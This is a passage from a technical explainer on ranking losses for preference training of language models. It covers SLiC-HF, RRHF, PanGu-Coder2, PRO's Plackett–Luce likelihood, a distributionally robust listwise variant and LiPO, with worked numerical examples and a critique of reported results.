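Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the better response must be at least e (about 2.7) times as probable as the worse one. For two responses of 40 tokens each, this is an average difference of only 0.025 in log probability per token.

For A and B, SLiC-HF's loss is 1 + 60 − 24 = 37, while RRHF's is 0.3. Most of the 37 comes from A's greater length. If A had only 20 tokens with the same average log-probability, its total would be −30 and the SLiC-HF loss would be 7.

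The size of a margin loss does not affect the size of its gradient, so a loss of 37 takes more training steps to eliminate than a loss of 7 but does not make each step larger. If the two total log-probabilities moved by equal amounts, A's would have to rise by 18.5 and B's fall by 18.5 before the loss reached zero. B's average log-probability would drop from −1.2 to about −2.1 per token, and the probability of the whole response would shrink by a factor of about 100 million, even though the reward model scores B almost as high as A. RRHF's loss would reach zero once both averages reached −1.35.

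Meanwhile, SLiC-HF's loss for B and C is zero because B, which is 30 tokens shorter, leads by 26 in total log-probability. The reward gap is much clearer for this pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives B about an 80% chance of beating C. Even so, the policy can keep assigning C's tokens higher probabilities on average than B's.

There is evidence that these large corrections can be useful. Decoders commonly use length normalization, which adjusts for length when comparing outputs. In the original SLiC experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that removing it lowered the average ROUGE of fine-tuned models by about 5%. Training with a ranking loss on total log-probabilities largely corrected the length bias in the scores. The models trained this way improved by 3.42% with length normalization and 3.31% without it.

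In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue against using the summed log probability. They say that when the better response is longer, the loss forces the policy to inflate the probabilities of long sequences, which increases the risk of degenerate text. Their method uses the average log probability per token, and when they removed the division by length, the models wrote longer but worse answers. They tested on open-ended chat, where response lengths vary far more than in the short summaries of the SLiC work.

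### How SLiC-HF makes its pairs

Zhao and colleagues sampled eight summaries of each Reddit post from the fine-tuned model, using a temperature of 0.7 and only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The ranking model compared the summaries in a knockout tournament, with four comparisons in the first round, two in the second and one in the final. This gave seven of the 28 possible pairs; in general, m candidates give m − 1 pairs. When they used the pointwise reward model instead, they scored all the summaries and sampled m pairs from the list.

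The tournament affects which responses the loss moves. If none of the seven pairs yet has the required lead, the winner is the better response in three pairs, so it receives a push of +3. The losing finalist, with two wins and one loss, receives +1. The two responses that lose in the second round receive zero, and the four that lose in the first round receive −1 each. A loss over all 28 pairs would instead push each response according to its rank, from +7 for the best to −7 for the worst.

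The loss also depends on the draw. In the running example, suppose that A meets B and C meets D in the first round, and A then beats C. The three losses are 37, 31 and 11. B, the second-best response, appears only as a loser, so the loss lowers its probability as strongly as D's. If A had met C and B had met D, B would have reached the final and appeared once as the winner and once as the loser. With four candidates and a random draw, the two best meet in the first round a third of the time.

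Zhao and colleagues also tested a direct variant that trains without sampling or a judge. It applies the same loss to the 64,000 human comparisons of summaries that would otherwise train the ranking model. Other models wrote those summaries, so the policy learns from text that it might rarely produce itself. The variant is nearly as simple as fine-tuning, but the policy's summaries grew longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to choose a stopping point, so the results still depended on a learned judge.

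### RRHF's results

For the main experiments, Yuan and colleagues used a public reward model trained on the Helpful and Harmless data. It agreed with the human choice on 68.49% of test pairs. They started from three 7-billion-parameter models: LLaMA, which had no instruction training; Alpaca, which had been trained on instructions; and a version of Alpaca they had fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses.

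| Starting model | Reward before | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

For scale, the preferred responses in the dataset had an average reward 0.24 higher than the rejected ones. The RRHF figure for Alpaca is an average over three runs, which ranged from −1.05 to −1.01.

In these runs, RRHF drew its candidates with diverse beam search, which looks for several probable but dissimilar responses. With top-p sampling, which draws tokens at random from the most probable ones, its Alpaca result improved to −0.96. PPO also used top-p sampling, so comparing −0.96 with PPO's −1.03 is arguably fairer.

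LLaMA's large gain came with worse perplexity, which here measures how unpredictable the output is to GPT-2. Perplexity rose from 20.78 to 67.12 with RRHF and to 42.53 with PPO. For Alpaca, it hardly changed with either method.

Human annotators compared the beam-search version of RRHF with PPO on 100 prompts. RRHF won 27 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 48. Against the preferred responses in the dataset, it won 59, lost 11 and tied 30.

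Some of the improvement came from the ranking loss. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and fine-tuned only on the highest-reward candidate, Alpaca's reward was −1.14, little better than the −1.18 it started with. With the ranking loss and the same candidates, the reward was −1.03.

The RRHF loss also partly achieved the ranking it targets. After training, the policy gave the human-preferred response the higher average log-probability in 61.75% of test pairs, up from 45.13%. PPO reached the same average reward, but its policy ordered only 46.03% of the pairs correctly. A policy can therefore learn to write higher-reward responses without learning to rank given responses by their average log-probability. Meng and colleagues found a similar result for DPO. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

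Two smaller experiments scored responses in other ways. In one, GPT-2 completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The starting model scored 0.539, PPO without a KL penalty 0.796 and RRHF 0.861. When Yuan and colleagues removed the dataset's own completions from the candidate lists, RRHF's score fell to 0.799, so most of its advantage over PPO depended on those completions.

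In the other, ChatGPT rated five responses to each prompt, including two of its own, for relevance, correctness, coherence and safety. Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca on these ratings and called the result Wombat. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 612 to 574 against a version of Alpaca trained to imitate ChatGPT's responses, and 548 to 669 against ChatGPT.

### SLiC-HF's results

Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written references. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters.

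| Training after the initial fine-tuning | Win rate against references | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.96% | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning on summaries that people preferred | 51.65% | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples | 65.43% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF directly on human comparisons | 82.92% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF on samples, pointwise reward model | 82.42% | 38.4 |
| SLiC-HF on samples, pairwise ranking model | 86.21% | 38.0 |

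The most informative comparisons in the table are between fine-tuning and the ranking loss on the same data. With the human comparisons, adding the rejected summaries through the ranking loss raised the win rate from about 52% to 83%. With the sampled summaries, it rose from 65% to 86%, or to 85.51% when the supervised term used the same best-of-eight summaries as the fine-tuned model. In both cases, learning which summaries were worse improved the policy substantially. SLiC-HF also raised the win rate of a larger, 11-billion-parameter policy from 62.34% to 96.10%.

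The ranking model often disagrees with people, so a rate of 96% can't mean that people would prefer those summaries 96% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues therefore asked people to compare four anonymous summaries of each of 100 posts, with three raters per post. The raters chose the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the two fine-tuned models 5% each, with no preference in the remaining 4%. The average quality rating was 3.82 out of 5 for SLiC-HF and 3.32 for the model fine-tuned on the best samples. SLiC-HF kept its advantage over the fine-tuned models among summaries of similar length. This is good evidence that the ranking loss improved the summaries and didn't merely satisfy the ranking model.

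### Limits of the comparisons with PPO

The evidence that either method matches PPO is much weaker. Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF and PPO using the same rewards that both were trained on. Equal scores show that both methods can raise the reward model's output, but not how much of either increase was real improvement rather than reward exploitation.

The human comparison is independent of the reward model but small. Only 52 of the 100 judgements were decisive, and their 27 to 25 split is compatible with a true RRHF win rate between about 38% and 66%. Pairs of annotators agreed on only 57.7% of the examples they both labelled. The result rules out a large difference between the methods, but not a moderate one in either direction. The annotators did not assess the top-p version, which had the highest reward in the main comparison.

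PPO might have performed better with different settings. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from a software library, where they were intended for a different 6-billion-parameter model. PPO is sensitive to such settings, which is one reason they wanted an alternative.

Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO themselves, because they considered it difficult to implement and tune correctly. They got the 66% preference for SLiC-HF by comparing its summaries with existing ones from the 6-billion-parameter PPO model in the 2020 Reddit work. The two fine-tuned starting models were about equally good, with no statistically significant difference between them, so a clearly better starting model doesn't explain SLiC-HF's result. But the systems differed in architecture, size, judge and training method. The comparison shows that a small model trained with SLiC-HF could compete with a well-known PPO model,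 but it doesn't show that the ranking loss would beat PPO under equal conditions.

### Both losses on the same data

The original experiments also can't show which of the two margin losses is better, since they used different tasks, models and judges. Meng and colleagues later ran both on the same data as baselines for their own method, SimPO, which uses RRHF's average log-probability, a margin and a pairwise logistic loss, with no supervised term. The table gives win rates for Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts.

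| Method | Base model, AlpacaEval 2 | Base model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 5.8% | 25.3% | 18.1% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 7.3% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

RRHF and SLiC-HF score within 1.5 points of each other in every column, with RRHF slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and SLiC-HF on Arena-Hard. It therefore made little practical difference here whether the loss used average log-probabilities without a margin, as in RRHF, or summed log-probabilities with a small margin, as in SLiC-HF. Both methods improved on the starting model in all four columns, but DPO beat them in three and SimPO in all four.

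These results come from Meng and colleagues, who developed a competing method and tested reduced versions of RRHF and SLiC-HF with only one pair of responses per prompt. For the instruct model, they sampled five responses, scored them with a small ranking model called PairRM, and kept the best and the worst. RRHF would normally have used all ten pairs. However, GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and had no part in ordering those five responses, so the instruct columns are better evidence of real quality than either method's original automatic scores.

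RRHF and SimPO use the same policy score, so the gap between them must come from the margin, the supervised term or the shape of the loss. Work by Wu and colleagues makes the shape an unlikely explanation. SimPO's logistic loss gives each pair a weight of σ(β(γ − M)), where M is the better response's lead. With β = 10 and γ = 0.3, the weight is 0.95 for a pair with no lead and 0.05 for a lead of 0.6. As β increases, the weighting approaches that of a margin loss, which switches abruptly from 1 to 0. SimPO's results improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and then levelled off, and the margin loss in RePO did about as well, with win rates of 51.1% for Llama and 66.6% for Gemma on AlpacaEval 2. A margin loss can therefore perform about as well as a smooth one when it has a suitable margin and no supervised term. RRHF lacks a suitable margin and includes a supervised term, and these experiments don't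 separate the effects of the two.

### RRHF for code: PanGu-Coder2

Researchers at Huawei adapted RRHF to programming within months of its publication. In *PanGu-Coder2*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started from StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, and scored solutions with tests instead of a reward model. They collected solutions to programming problems from StarCoder and from stronger teacher models, ran each one, and gave it one of four scores depending on whether it failed to compile, crashed, passed some tests or passed them all.

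Each prompt had one teacher solution and one student solution. Shen and colleagues discarded the pairs in which the student scored higher and ranked the teacher first in ties, so the teacher's solution was always the better response. They also multiplied RRHF's loss by the difference in scores:

L_rank = (r_teacher − r_student) · max(0, p_student − p_teacher)

This version uses the label values as well as their order. If the teacher's solution passes every test, the ranking loss pushes harder against a student solution that fails to compile than against one that passes some tests. The ranking loss still becomes zero as soon as the two average log-probabilities are equal. Shen and colleagues also kept RRHF's supervised term, applied to the teacher's solution.

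PanGu-Coder2 solved 62.20% of the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, on its first attempt. StarCoder solved 32.93%, and WizardCoder, a version of StarCoder fine-tuned on similar synthetic problems, solved 59.80%. PanGu-Coder2's lead over WizardCoder was four problems. The lead was clearer on 300 recent LeetCode problems, of which PanGu-Coder2 solved 72, WizardCoder 58 and StarCoder 33.

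Tests are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and these gains show up in programs that run correctly. However, it is unclear how much the ranking loss contributed, because Shen and colleagues did not train a version without it. The teacher always ranked first, so the supervised term and the ranking loss both pushed the policy towards the teacher's solutions. Fine-tuning on those solutions alone might have produced much of the improvement. Accuracy also rose as the training set grew from 18,000 problems to 68,000.

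## The Plackett–Luce likelihood: PRO

RRHF and SLiC-HF stop training on a pair once the better response leads by enough. PRO, introduced by Song and colleagues, instead minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the whole ordering under the Plackett–Luce model.

### Building the likelihood

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of choosing the best response from the full list, then the best of those that remain, until only one is left. At each stage, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to e^s, where s is its policy score. If y₁ is the best response and y_K the worst, the loss is

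L = −Σ log( e^(s_k) / (e^(s_k) + e^(s_(k+1)) + … + e^(s_K)) ), summed over k = 1, …, K − 1

PRO's policy score is the average log-probability per token, so A, B, C and D in the running example have scores of −1.5, −1.2, −1.0 and −2.0. The loss has three stages:

| Stage | Remaining responses | Correct choice | Probability of the correct choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 21.7% | 1.53 |
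| 2 | B, C, D | B | 37.4% | 0.98 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 73.1% | 0.31 |

The total loss is 2.82, so the whole ordering has a probability of 5.9%. If all the scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orderings would have a probability of 4.2%, and the loss would be 3.18. The policy does slightly better because it already ranks D last.

### The gradient

Suppose the correct choice at some stage has probability p. A gradient step on that stage's loss raises the correct choice's score with a weight of 1 − p and lowers each other remaining candidate's score with a weight equal to that candidate's own probability of being the choice. The weights on the wrong candidates therefore also add up to 1 − p, and the most likely wrong candidate's score is lowered the most.

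| Response | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.78 | | | +0.78 |
| B | −0.29 | +0.63 | | +0.33 |
| C | −0.36 | −0.46 | +0.27 | −0.55 |
| D | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.57 |

(B's total differs from the sum of its entries by 0.01 because of rounding.) C has the highest score of the four, so the first two stages push it down the most. RRHF's loss doesn't move D because D is already last, but the Plackett–Luce loss pushes D down about as strongly as C.

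The best response appears in only one stage, while the worst appears in all of them. If all four scores were equal, the total pushes on A, B, C and D would be +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The upward push on the best response never exceeds 1, however long the list, but the downward push on the worst can approach K − 1. A policy that starts with no preference among the candidates therefore first learns to make the worst one less probable.

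Averaging over tokens adds to this. In the running example, responses C and D receive nearly the same total push, but each of D's 10 tokens receives −0.057 and each of C's 50 tokens receives −0.011.

### Two responses

With K = 2 there is only one stage, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s₁) gives

L = −log( e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) ) = log(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))) = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

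With two responses, PRO's ranking term is the pairwise logistic loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* points out that this is DPO's loss when the policy score is DPO's log-ratio. PRO therefore has the same basic form as DPO in this case, but it uses a different policy score and temperature and adds a supervised term.

The policy score strongly affects how long the loss keeps pushing responses apart. The push on a pair is σ(−lead), which falls to 5% only when the better response leads by 2.9. If the score is an average log-probability, the better response's typical token must then be about 19 times as probable as the worse one's. SimPO multiplies the same average by a constant, and with the settings described earlier, its push falls to 5% at a lead of 0.6. PRO without its temperature has no such multiplier. Since an average log-probability cannot rise above zero,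 A can gain at most 1.5, so most of a large lead has to come from lowering the other responses' scores.

### Are orderings random draws?

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, shows that the Plackett–Luce model of how rankings arise is equivalent to Luce's choice axiom, which requires the relative odds of choosing one item over another to stay the same whatever other items are available. With the scores above, A has a 43% probability of beating B, whether the list contains only those two or also C and D.

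This is convenient because lists of different lengths and compositions can then train the same scores. It is less convincing when a list contains near-copies, which are common among samples from one policy. Suppose the list also contained a paraphrase of C with the same score. A's chance of coming first would drop from 21.7% to 16.0%, although seeing C twice would not change anyone's preference for A over C. The first-stage push against C's content would rise from 0.36 to 0.53, so the loss would penalize an answer more heavily just because the policy produced it twice.

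The more serious difficulty is that the Plackett–Luce model assumes that rankings vary. If the rewards in the running example were the true scores and each ranking were drawn at random from the model, the ordering A, B, C, D would come up only 29% of the time, and B would rank above A 48% of the time. Averaged over many draws, the loss would be lowest when the gaps in policy score equalled the gaps in reward: 0.1 between A and B, 1.4 between B and C, and 1.5 between C and D. The policy would then score A and B almost equally, and the gradients from different draws would cancel.

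But a reward model that sorts the list always returns the order A, B, C, D. B is never ranked ahead of A, so nothing offsets the push to separate their scores. The loss keeps falling as the scores spread out and never reaches a minimum. If each response leads the next by the same amount, the loss is 1.16 for a lead of 1, 0.41 for a lead of 2 and 0.06 for a lead of 4.

The same problem arises in ranking sports competitors. According to Hunter, a finite best estimate exists if and only if, for every division of the competitors into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. If one group wins every contest between the two, each doubling of its members' strengths makes the results more probable, so no finite estimate is best. Hunter's example is the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car racing series, which had 36 races and 87 drivers. Four drivers came last in every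 race they entered, so he had to remove them before fitting the model.

A list with a single fixed ordering always fails this condition, because no response ever beats the first one. Song and colleagues note that the Plackett–Luce model normally combines many rankings of the same competitors, whereas each of PRO's rankings contains different candidates. A NASCAR driver may race 36 times in a season, but a sampled response is usually ranked only once, so the top response in each list has no losses and the bottom response has no wins.

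Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap between them. The best policy under DPO's objective then gives the losing response a probability of zero, no matter how strong the KL penalty is. Even if only 80% of people would prefer the first response, a dataset with a few labels for the pair may show unanimous agreement, and a dataset with one label always will.

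They also explain why reinforcement learning with a separate reward model suffers less. In practice, the reward model underfits such data and assigns finite reward gaps, which keep the policy near the reference model. PRO's longer lists come from a reward model with finite gaps, but sorting discards the gaps, so a narrow lead of A over B is treated as a certain preference.

The objection is strictly true only for a policy that can set every score independently and trains forever. Song and colleagues made two passes over the data, and a language model shares its parameters across all prompts. If the reward model ranks concise answers first for some prompts and last for others, the updates that affect conciseness partly cancel, much as they would with random draws. They don't cancel for a feature that the reward model favours in every list. If a friendly closing line always improved an answer's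 rank, the loss would keep making such lines more probable for as long as training continued.

A list that is sorted the same way every time contains no disagreement from which to learn how close two responses are, and changing the model of rankings does not fix this. Haldar and colleagues mention a 2026 method called RCPO, which extends the approach to other models, including the Mallows family, where an ordering is less probable the further it is from a central one.

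Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, IPO, whose loss is the squared difference between a pair's lead and a fixed target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) calculates that this target is 0.5 for every pair in DPO's scaled policy score, and criticizes the uniformity. The target is too large for A and B, whose rewards differ by 0.1, and too small for A and D, whose rewards differ by 3.0. IPO stops the loss from pushing the lead up endlessly, but like a bare ordering, it treats a near-tie the same as a clear win.

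### PRO's temperature

Song and colleagues did not want to treat all the lower-ranked responses alike. A response that is only slightly worse than the correct choice should receive a light penalty, they argued, and a much worse one a heavy penalty. They therefore divided each score by a temperature equal to one over the reward gap, which is the same as multiplying the score by the gap. At stage k, the score of a lower-ranked response yᵢ is multiplied by r_k − rᵢ. The score of the correct choice y_k is multiplied by the largest gap at that stage, r_k − r_K. The probability of the correct choice becomes

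e^((r_k − r_K)·s_k) / ( e^((r_k − r_K)·s_k) + Σ e^((r_k − rᵢ)·sᵢ) ), with the sum over i > k

For two responses, both scores have the same multiplier, and the loss is −log σ((r₁ − r₂)(s₁ − s₂)). A list of only A and B would have a multiplier of 0.1 and a push of 0.05, and a list of only A and D would have a multiplier of 3.0 and a push of 0.55. The pair with the larger reward gap gets the larger push, as Song and colleagues intended.

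Longer lists behave differently because the multipliers within a stage are not all equal. In the first stage of the running example, A and D are multiplied by 3.0, C by 1.5 and B by 0.1. Their scores become −4.5 for A, −0.12 for B, −1.5 for C and −6.0 for D. All log-probabilities are negative, so a small multiplier moves a score towards zero, and B, which is almost as good as A, now receives most of the probability. A's probability of being chosen drops from 21.7% to 1.0%, and the total loss rises from 2.82 to 7.03.

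The unequal multipliers also remove the invariance to a common shift. Adding the same amount c to every score adds (r_k − r_K)·c to the exponent of the correct choice but only (r_k − rᵢ)·c to that of a lower-ranked response, which is never more. Differentiating the loss gives

dL/dc = −Σ_k Σ_(i>k) p_(k,i) · (rᵢ − r_K)

where p_(k,i) is the probability of wrongly choosing yᵢ at stage k. No reward in the list is below r_K, so the expression is never positive: making all the candidates more probable lowers the loss. In the running example, a rise of 0.1 in all four averages reduces it from 7.03 to 6.64. For K = 2, the only wrong choice is the last response itself, so rᵢ − r_K is zero and the invariance returns.

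The total push on each response shows how much this changes:

| Response | RRHF | Plackett–Luce | Plackett–Luce with PRO's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +0.78 | +2.97 |
| B | 0 | +0.33 | +2.50 |
| C | −2 | −0.55 | −1.26 |
| D | 0 | −0.57 | −0.31 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | +3.9 |

With the temperature, the loss raises good responses much more than it lowers bad ones. In the first stage, its effect on A is almost the same as fine-tuning on A with a weight of 3. This may help keep the text fluent, because the loss no longer ignores the overall level of the probabilities. But Song and colleagues described a different effect. D is much worse than A, yet the first stage pushes D down by less than 0.01, compared with 0.08 for B, because D's large multiplier has already put its score far below the others.

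Because of the temperature, PRO also uses the values of the rewards as well as their order. Adding a constant to all the rewards still changes nothing, but multiplying them by 10 makes every multiplier ten times as large, so PRO is sensitive to the reward model's scale. If a response has the same reward as the correct choice, its multiplier is zero, and its scaled score stays at zero whatever the policy does. The correct choice's score cannot be above zero, so its probability cannot exceed one half.

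Removing the temperature made little difference when Song and colleagues kept the supervised term. In three experiments, the average reward changed from 55.35 to 55.04, from 58.72 to 58.40 and from 67.97 to 68.40. The effect was much larger when they also removed the supervised term.

### PRO's results

For the main experiments, Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the Helpful and Harmless data, which has two responses per prompt. They also made two versions with a third response, from Alpaca in one and ChatGPT in the other, and used a reward model to rank the responses in each. A second reward model scored the results from 0 to 100.

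| Training method | Two original responses | With one from Alpaca | With one from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

LLaMA scored 38.94 before training, and ChatGPT scored 68.48. PRO did best in two of the three settings and came second to DPO in the third. Its largest advantage was with ChatGPT's responses, where it scored higher than DPO on all four parts of the test data and almost matched ChatGPT.

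PRO's 2.6-point lead over DPO on two responses can't come from ranking a whole list, because both methods use a pairwise logistic loss there. Removing the temperature lowered PRO's score by only 0.3 points, so most of the lead must come from the averaged score, the supervised term or the training settings. The lead was largest on the harmlessness prompts, where PRO scored 62.96 and DPO 54.43. On the three sets of helpfulness prompts together, weighted by size, it was only about 0.4. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it depends mainly on politeness and style, while helpful answers require knowledge that a small model lacks. On the harmlessness prompts, PRO had a lower BLEU score than DPO, 12.05 against 16.29. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference response, so PRO's answers there scored higher with the second reward model but were less similar to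 the dataset's text.

Another ablation removed the later stages of the likelihood and kept only the first, which picks out the best response. With three responses per prompt, this lowered the reward from 58.72 to 58.11 with Alpaca's responses and from 67.97 to 67.75 with ChatGPT's. Ordering the other two responses helped a little, but the first stage alone achieved nearly the same reward.

These scores are more credible than the automatic scores for RRHF because they came from a separate reward model from the one used in training, while RRHF's came from the reward model that had ordered its candidates. Two reward models can still make the same mistakes, so Song and colleagues also asked people and GPT-4 to compare PRO's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. PRO's answers in this comparison came from the policy trained on two responses per prompt.

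| Judge | PRO wins | Tie | PRO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 22.5% | 56.25% | 21.25% |
| GPT-4 | 55.0% | 4.4% | 40.6% |

Annotators seem to have found PRO's answers about as good as the responses people had preferred in the dataset. Song and colleagues write that both the annotators and GPT-4 significantly favoured PRO, but the human figures do not support this. They are consistent with about 20 prompts from each of the dataset's four parts, which would make 18 wins and 17 losses. GPT-4 preferred PRO more clearly on average, but on one part PRO won 27.5% and lost 60%. Matching the preferred responses is respectable for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, but it is weak evidence about the loss, because nobody compared PRO's answers directly with DPO's or RRHF's.

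### Allowing for a wrong ordering

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, keeps the Plackett–Luce likelihood but stops treating the ordering as certain. It assumes that the observed ordering is right with a probability of at least 1 − ρ, and that the remaining probability ρ may fall on any other ordering. Training then minimizes the loss for the least favourable case, which is

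L_robust = (1 − ρ) · L(observed ordering) + ρ · L(worst-case ordering)

The worst-case ordering is the one with the highest loss under the current policy. It lists the responses from the lowest policy score to the highest, because swapping two neighbours changes only one denominator in the likelihood, and the loss is higher when the response with the higher score comes second. Sorting by score therefore avoids computing the loss for every possible ordering, of which a list of eight responses has 40,320. For the averages in the running example, the worst-case ordering is D, A, B, C, with a loss of 4.21. With ρ = 0.05, the combined loss is 0.95 × 2.82 + 0.05 × 4.21 = 2.89.

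This gives the loss a minimum, because once the policy has learned the observed ordering, the worst case is its exact reverse, and the loss for the reverse grows as the scores move apart. For two responses, the minimum is where the preferred response's score leads by log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 for ρ = 0.05 and 2.2 for ρ = 0.10. However, ρ is the same for every list, so a pair like A and B gets the same target as a pair like A and D. The method restores some uncertainty about the ordering but doesn't use the reward model's information about which comparisons are uncertain.

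The offline experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four scored responses per prompt, and log-ratios as policy scores. The experimenters damaged some training orderings by either swapping the two neighbours with the closest scores or moving a lower-ranked response to first place. They then measured how well the trained policy's ordering agreed with undamaged orderings of new lists, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The robust results here are for ρ = 0.05.

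| Training orderings | Qwen3-0.6B, usual loss | Qwen3-0.6B, robust loss | Qwen3-8B, usual loss | Qwen3-8B, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped in 40% of lists | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Closest pair swapped in all lists | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong response first in 40% of lists | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
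| Wrong response first in all lists | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The usual loss was surprisingly robust to swapped near-ties. Even when every training list contained one, the larger model's agreement fell only from 0.362 to 0.322. Placing a wrong response first was far more harmful, because the first stage of the loss then treats every other candidate, including the best one, as a wrong choice.

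The robust loss did better than the usual loss in all the damaged conditions and slightly worse on undamaged data, but most of the differences are small. The paper gives two values, 0.284 and 0.261, for what appears to be the same setting (the smaller model on undamaged data with ρ = 0.10). These differ by more than any gain in the table outside the last row. The last row is also the least realistic condition, with the wrong response on top of every list. The method also needs careful tuning. With ρ = 0.10, agreement was lower than with the usual loss in nine of the ten comparisons, and with ρ = 0.5 the smaller model lost most of its ability to rank.

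In the online experiments, the policy generated its own candidates during training and a 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. GPT-4, which played no part in training, compared the trained policy's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. With four candidates per prompt, the smaller model's win rate stayed at 5.9% with the usual loss and rose to 10.5% with the robust loss (ρ = 0.02). The larger model's win rate started at 24.6%, then fell to 23.8% with the usual loss and rose to 28.9% with the robust loss (ρ = 0.05).

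These results are closer to ordinary use than those on the damaged datasets, because the errors come from the reward model itself. The percentages are consistent with a test set of roughly 256 prompts, so each gain over the usual loss amounts to about a dozen answers. The best value of ρ differed between the two models. With only two candidates, the robust loss helped about half as much, raising the win rates from 7.8% to 10.2% and from 25.0% to 27.7%.

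## Learning-to-rank losses: LiPO

A sorted list doesn't record how much better one response is than the next, and PRO's likelihood treats the list's order as certain. Researchers in learning to rank have developed many losses for a similar problem, ranking web pages in search engines. Liu and colleagues applied these losses to language models in LiPO.

### Ranking web pages

A search engine receives a query, gives each document a score, and shows the documents from the highest score to the lowest. Its training data contain relevance labels, numbers that record how well each document answers the query. A common measure of the resulting order is discounted cumulative gain:

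DCG = Σ G_i / D(τ(i)), with G_i = 2^(ψ_i) − 1 and D(τ) = log(1 + τ)

Here ψ_i is the relevance label of document i and τ(i) is its position in the results. The gain G_i grows with relevance, and the discount D reduces the value of a relevant document that appears far down the results.

Suppose three pages have the labels 3, 2 and 0, so their gains are 7, 3 and 0. With natural logarithms, the best order has a DCG of 12.8. Swapping the last two pages lowers it to 12.3, but swapping the first two lowers it to 10.7. Normalized DCG, or NDCG, divides the DCG by its highest possible value for that query, so a perfect order scores 1.

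Gradient descent can't optimize DCG directly, because DCG stays constant as scores change until two documents swap ranks, and then it jumps. Researchers therefore train on smoother losses. Pointwise losses compare each document's score with its own label, pairwise losses compare two documents at a time, and listwise losses depend on the list as a whole.

### From documents to responses

In LiPO, the prompt replaces the query and the K responses replace the documents. The policy score is DPO's log-ratio multiplied by β, and each response has a label value between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues could then match existing alignment methods to losses that were already known in search:

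| Loss | Type | Earlier use in search | Alignment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Pointwise | | |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Pointwise | | |
| Margin loss | Pairwise | RankSVM, 2002 | SLiC-HF, RRHF |
| Pairwise logistic loss | Pairwise | RankNet, 2005 | DPO |
| Softmax cross-entropy | Listwise | ListNet, 2007 | NCE, 2024 |
| Plackett–Luce likelihood | Listwise | ListMLE, 2008 | PRO, listwise DPO |
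| Lambda loss | Listwise | LambdaRank, 2006; LambdaLoss, 2018 | LiPO-λ |

The table matches the shapes of the losses only, not the policy scores or the supervised terms.

### LiPO-λ step by step

LiPO-λ starts with the label values, each response's average win probability according to a ranking model. The comparison of a response with itself counts as 0.5:

ψ_k = (1/K) · Σ P(y_k beats y_i), summed over i = 1, …, K

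In the running example, the Bradley–Terry probabilities give label values of 0.70 for A, 0.68 for B, 0.42 for C and 0.20 for D. These average 0.5, as in any list, because the two win probabilities of each pair add up to 1. Four excellent responses can therefore have the same labels as four terrible ones.

The gains 2^ψ − 1 are 0.62, 0.60, 0.34 and 0.15. The discount depends on the policy's current ranking, not the reward model's. With the log-ratio scores from the earlier example (0.20, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.20), the policy already ranks the responses in the order A, B, C, D, so 1/D is 1.44, 0.91, 0.72 and 0.62 for the four positions.

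Each pair then receives a lambda weight:

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D(τ(i)) − 1/D(τ(j))|

This is exactly how much DCG would change if the two responses traded places. The loss is the pairwise logistic loss with these weights:

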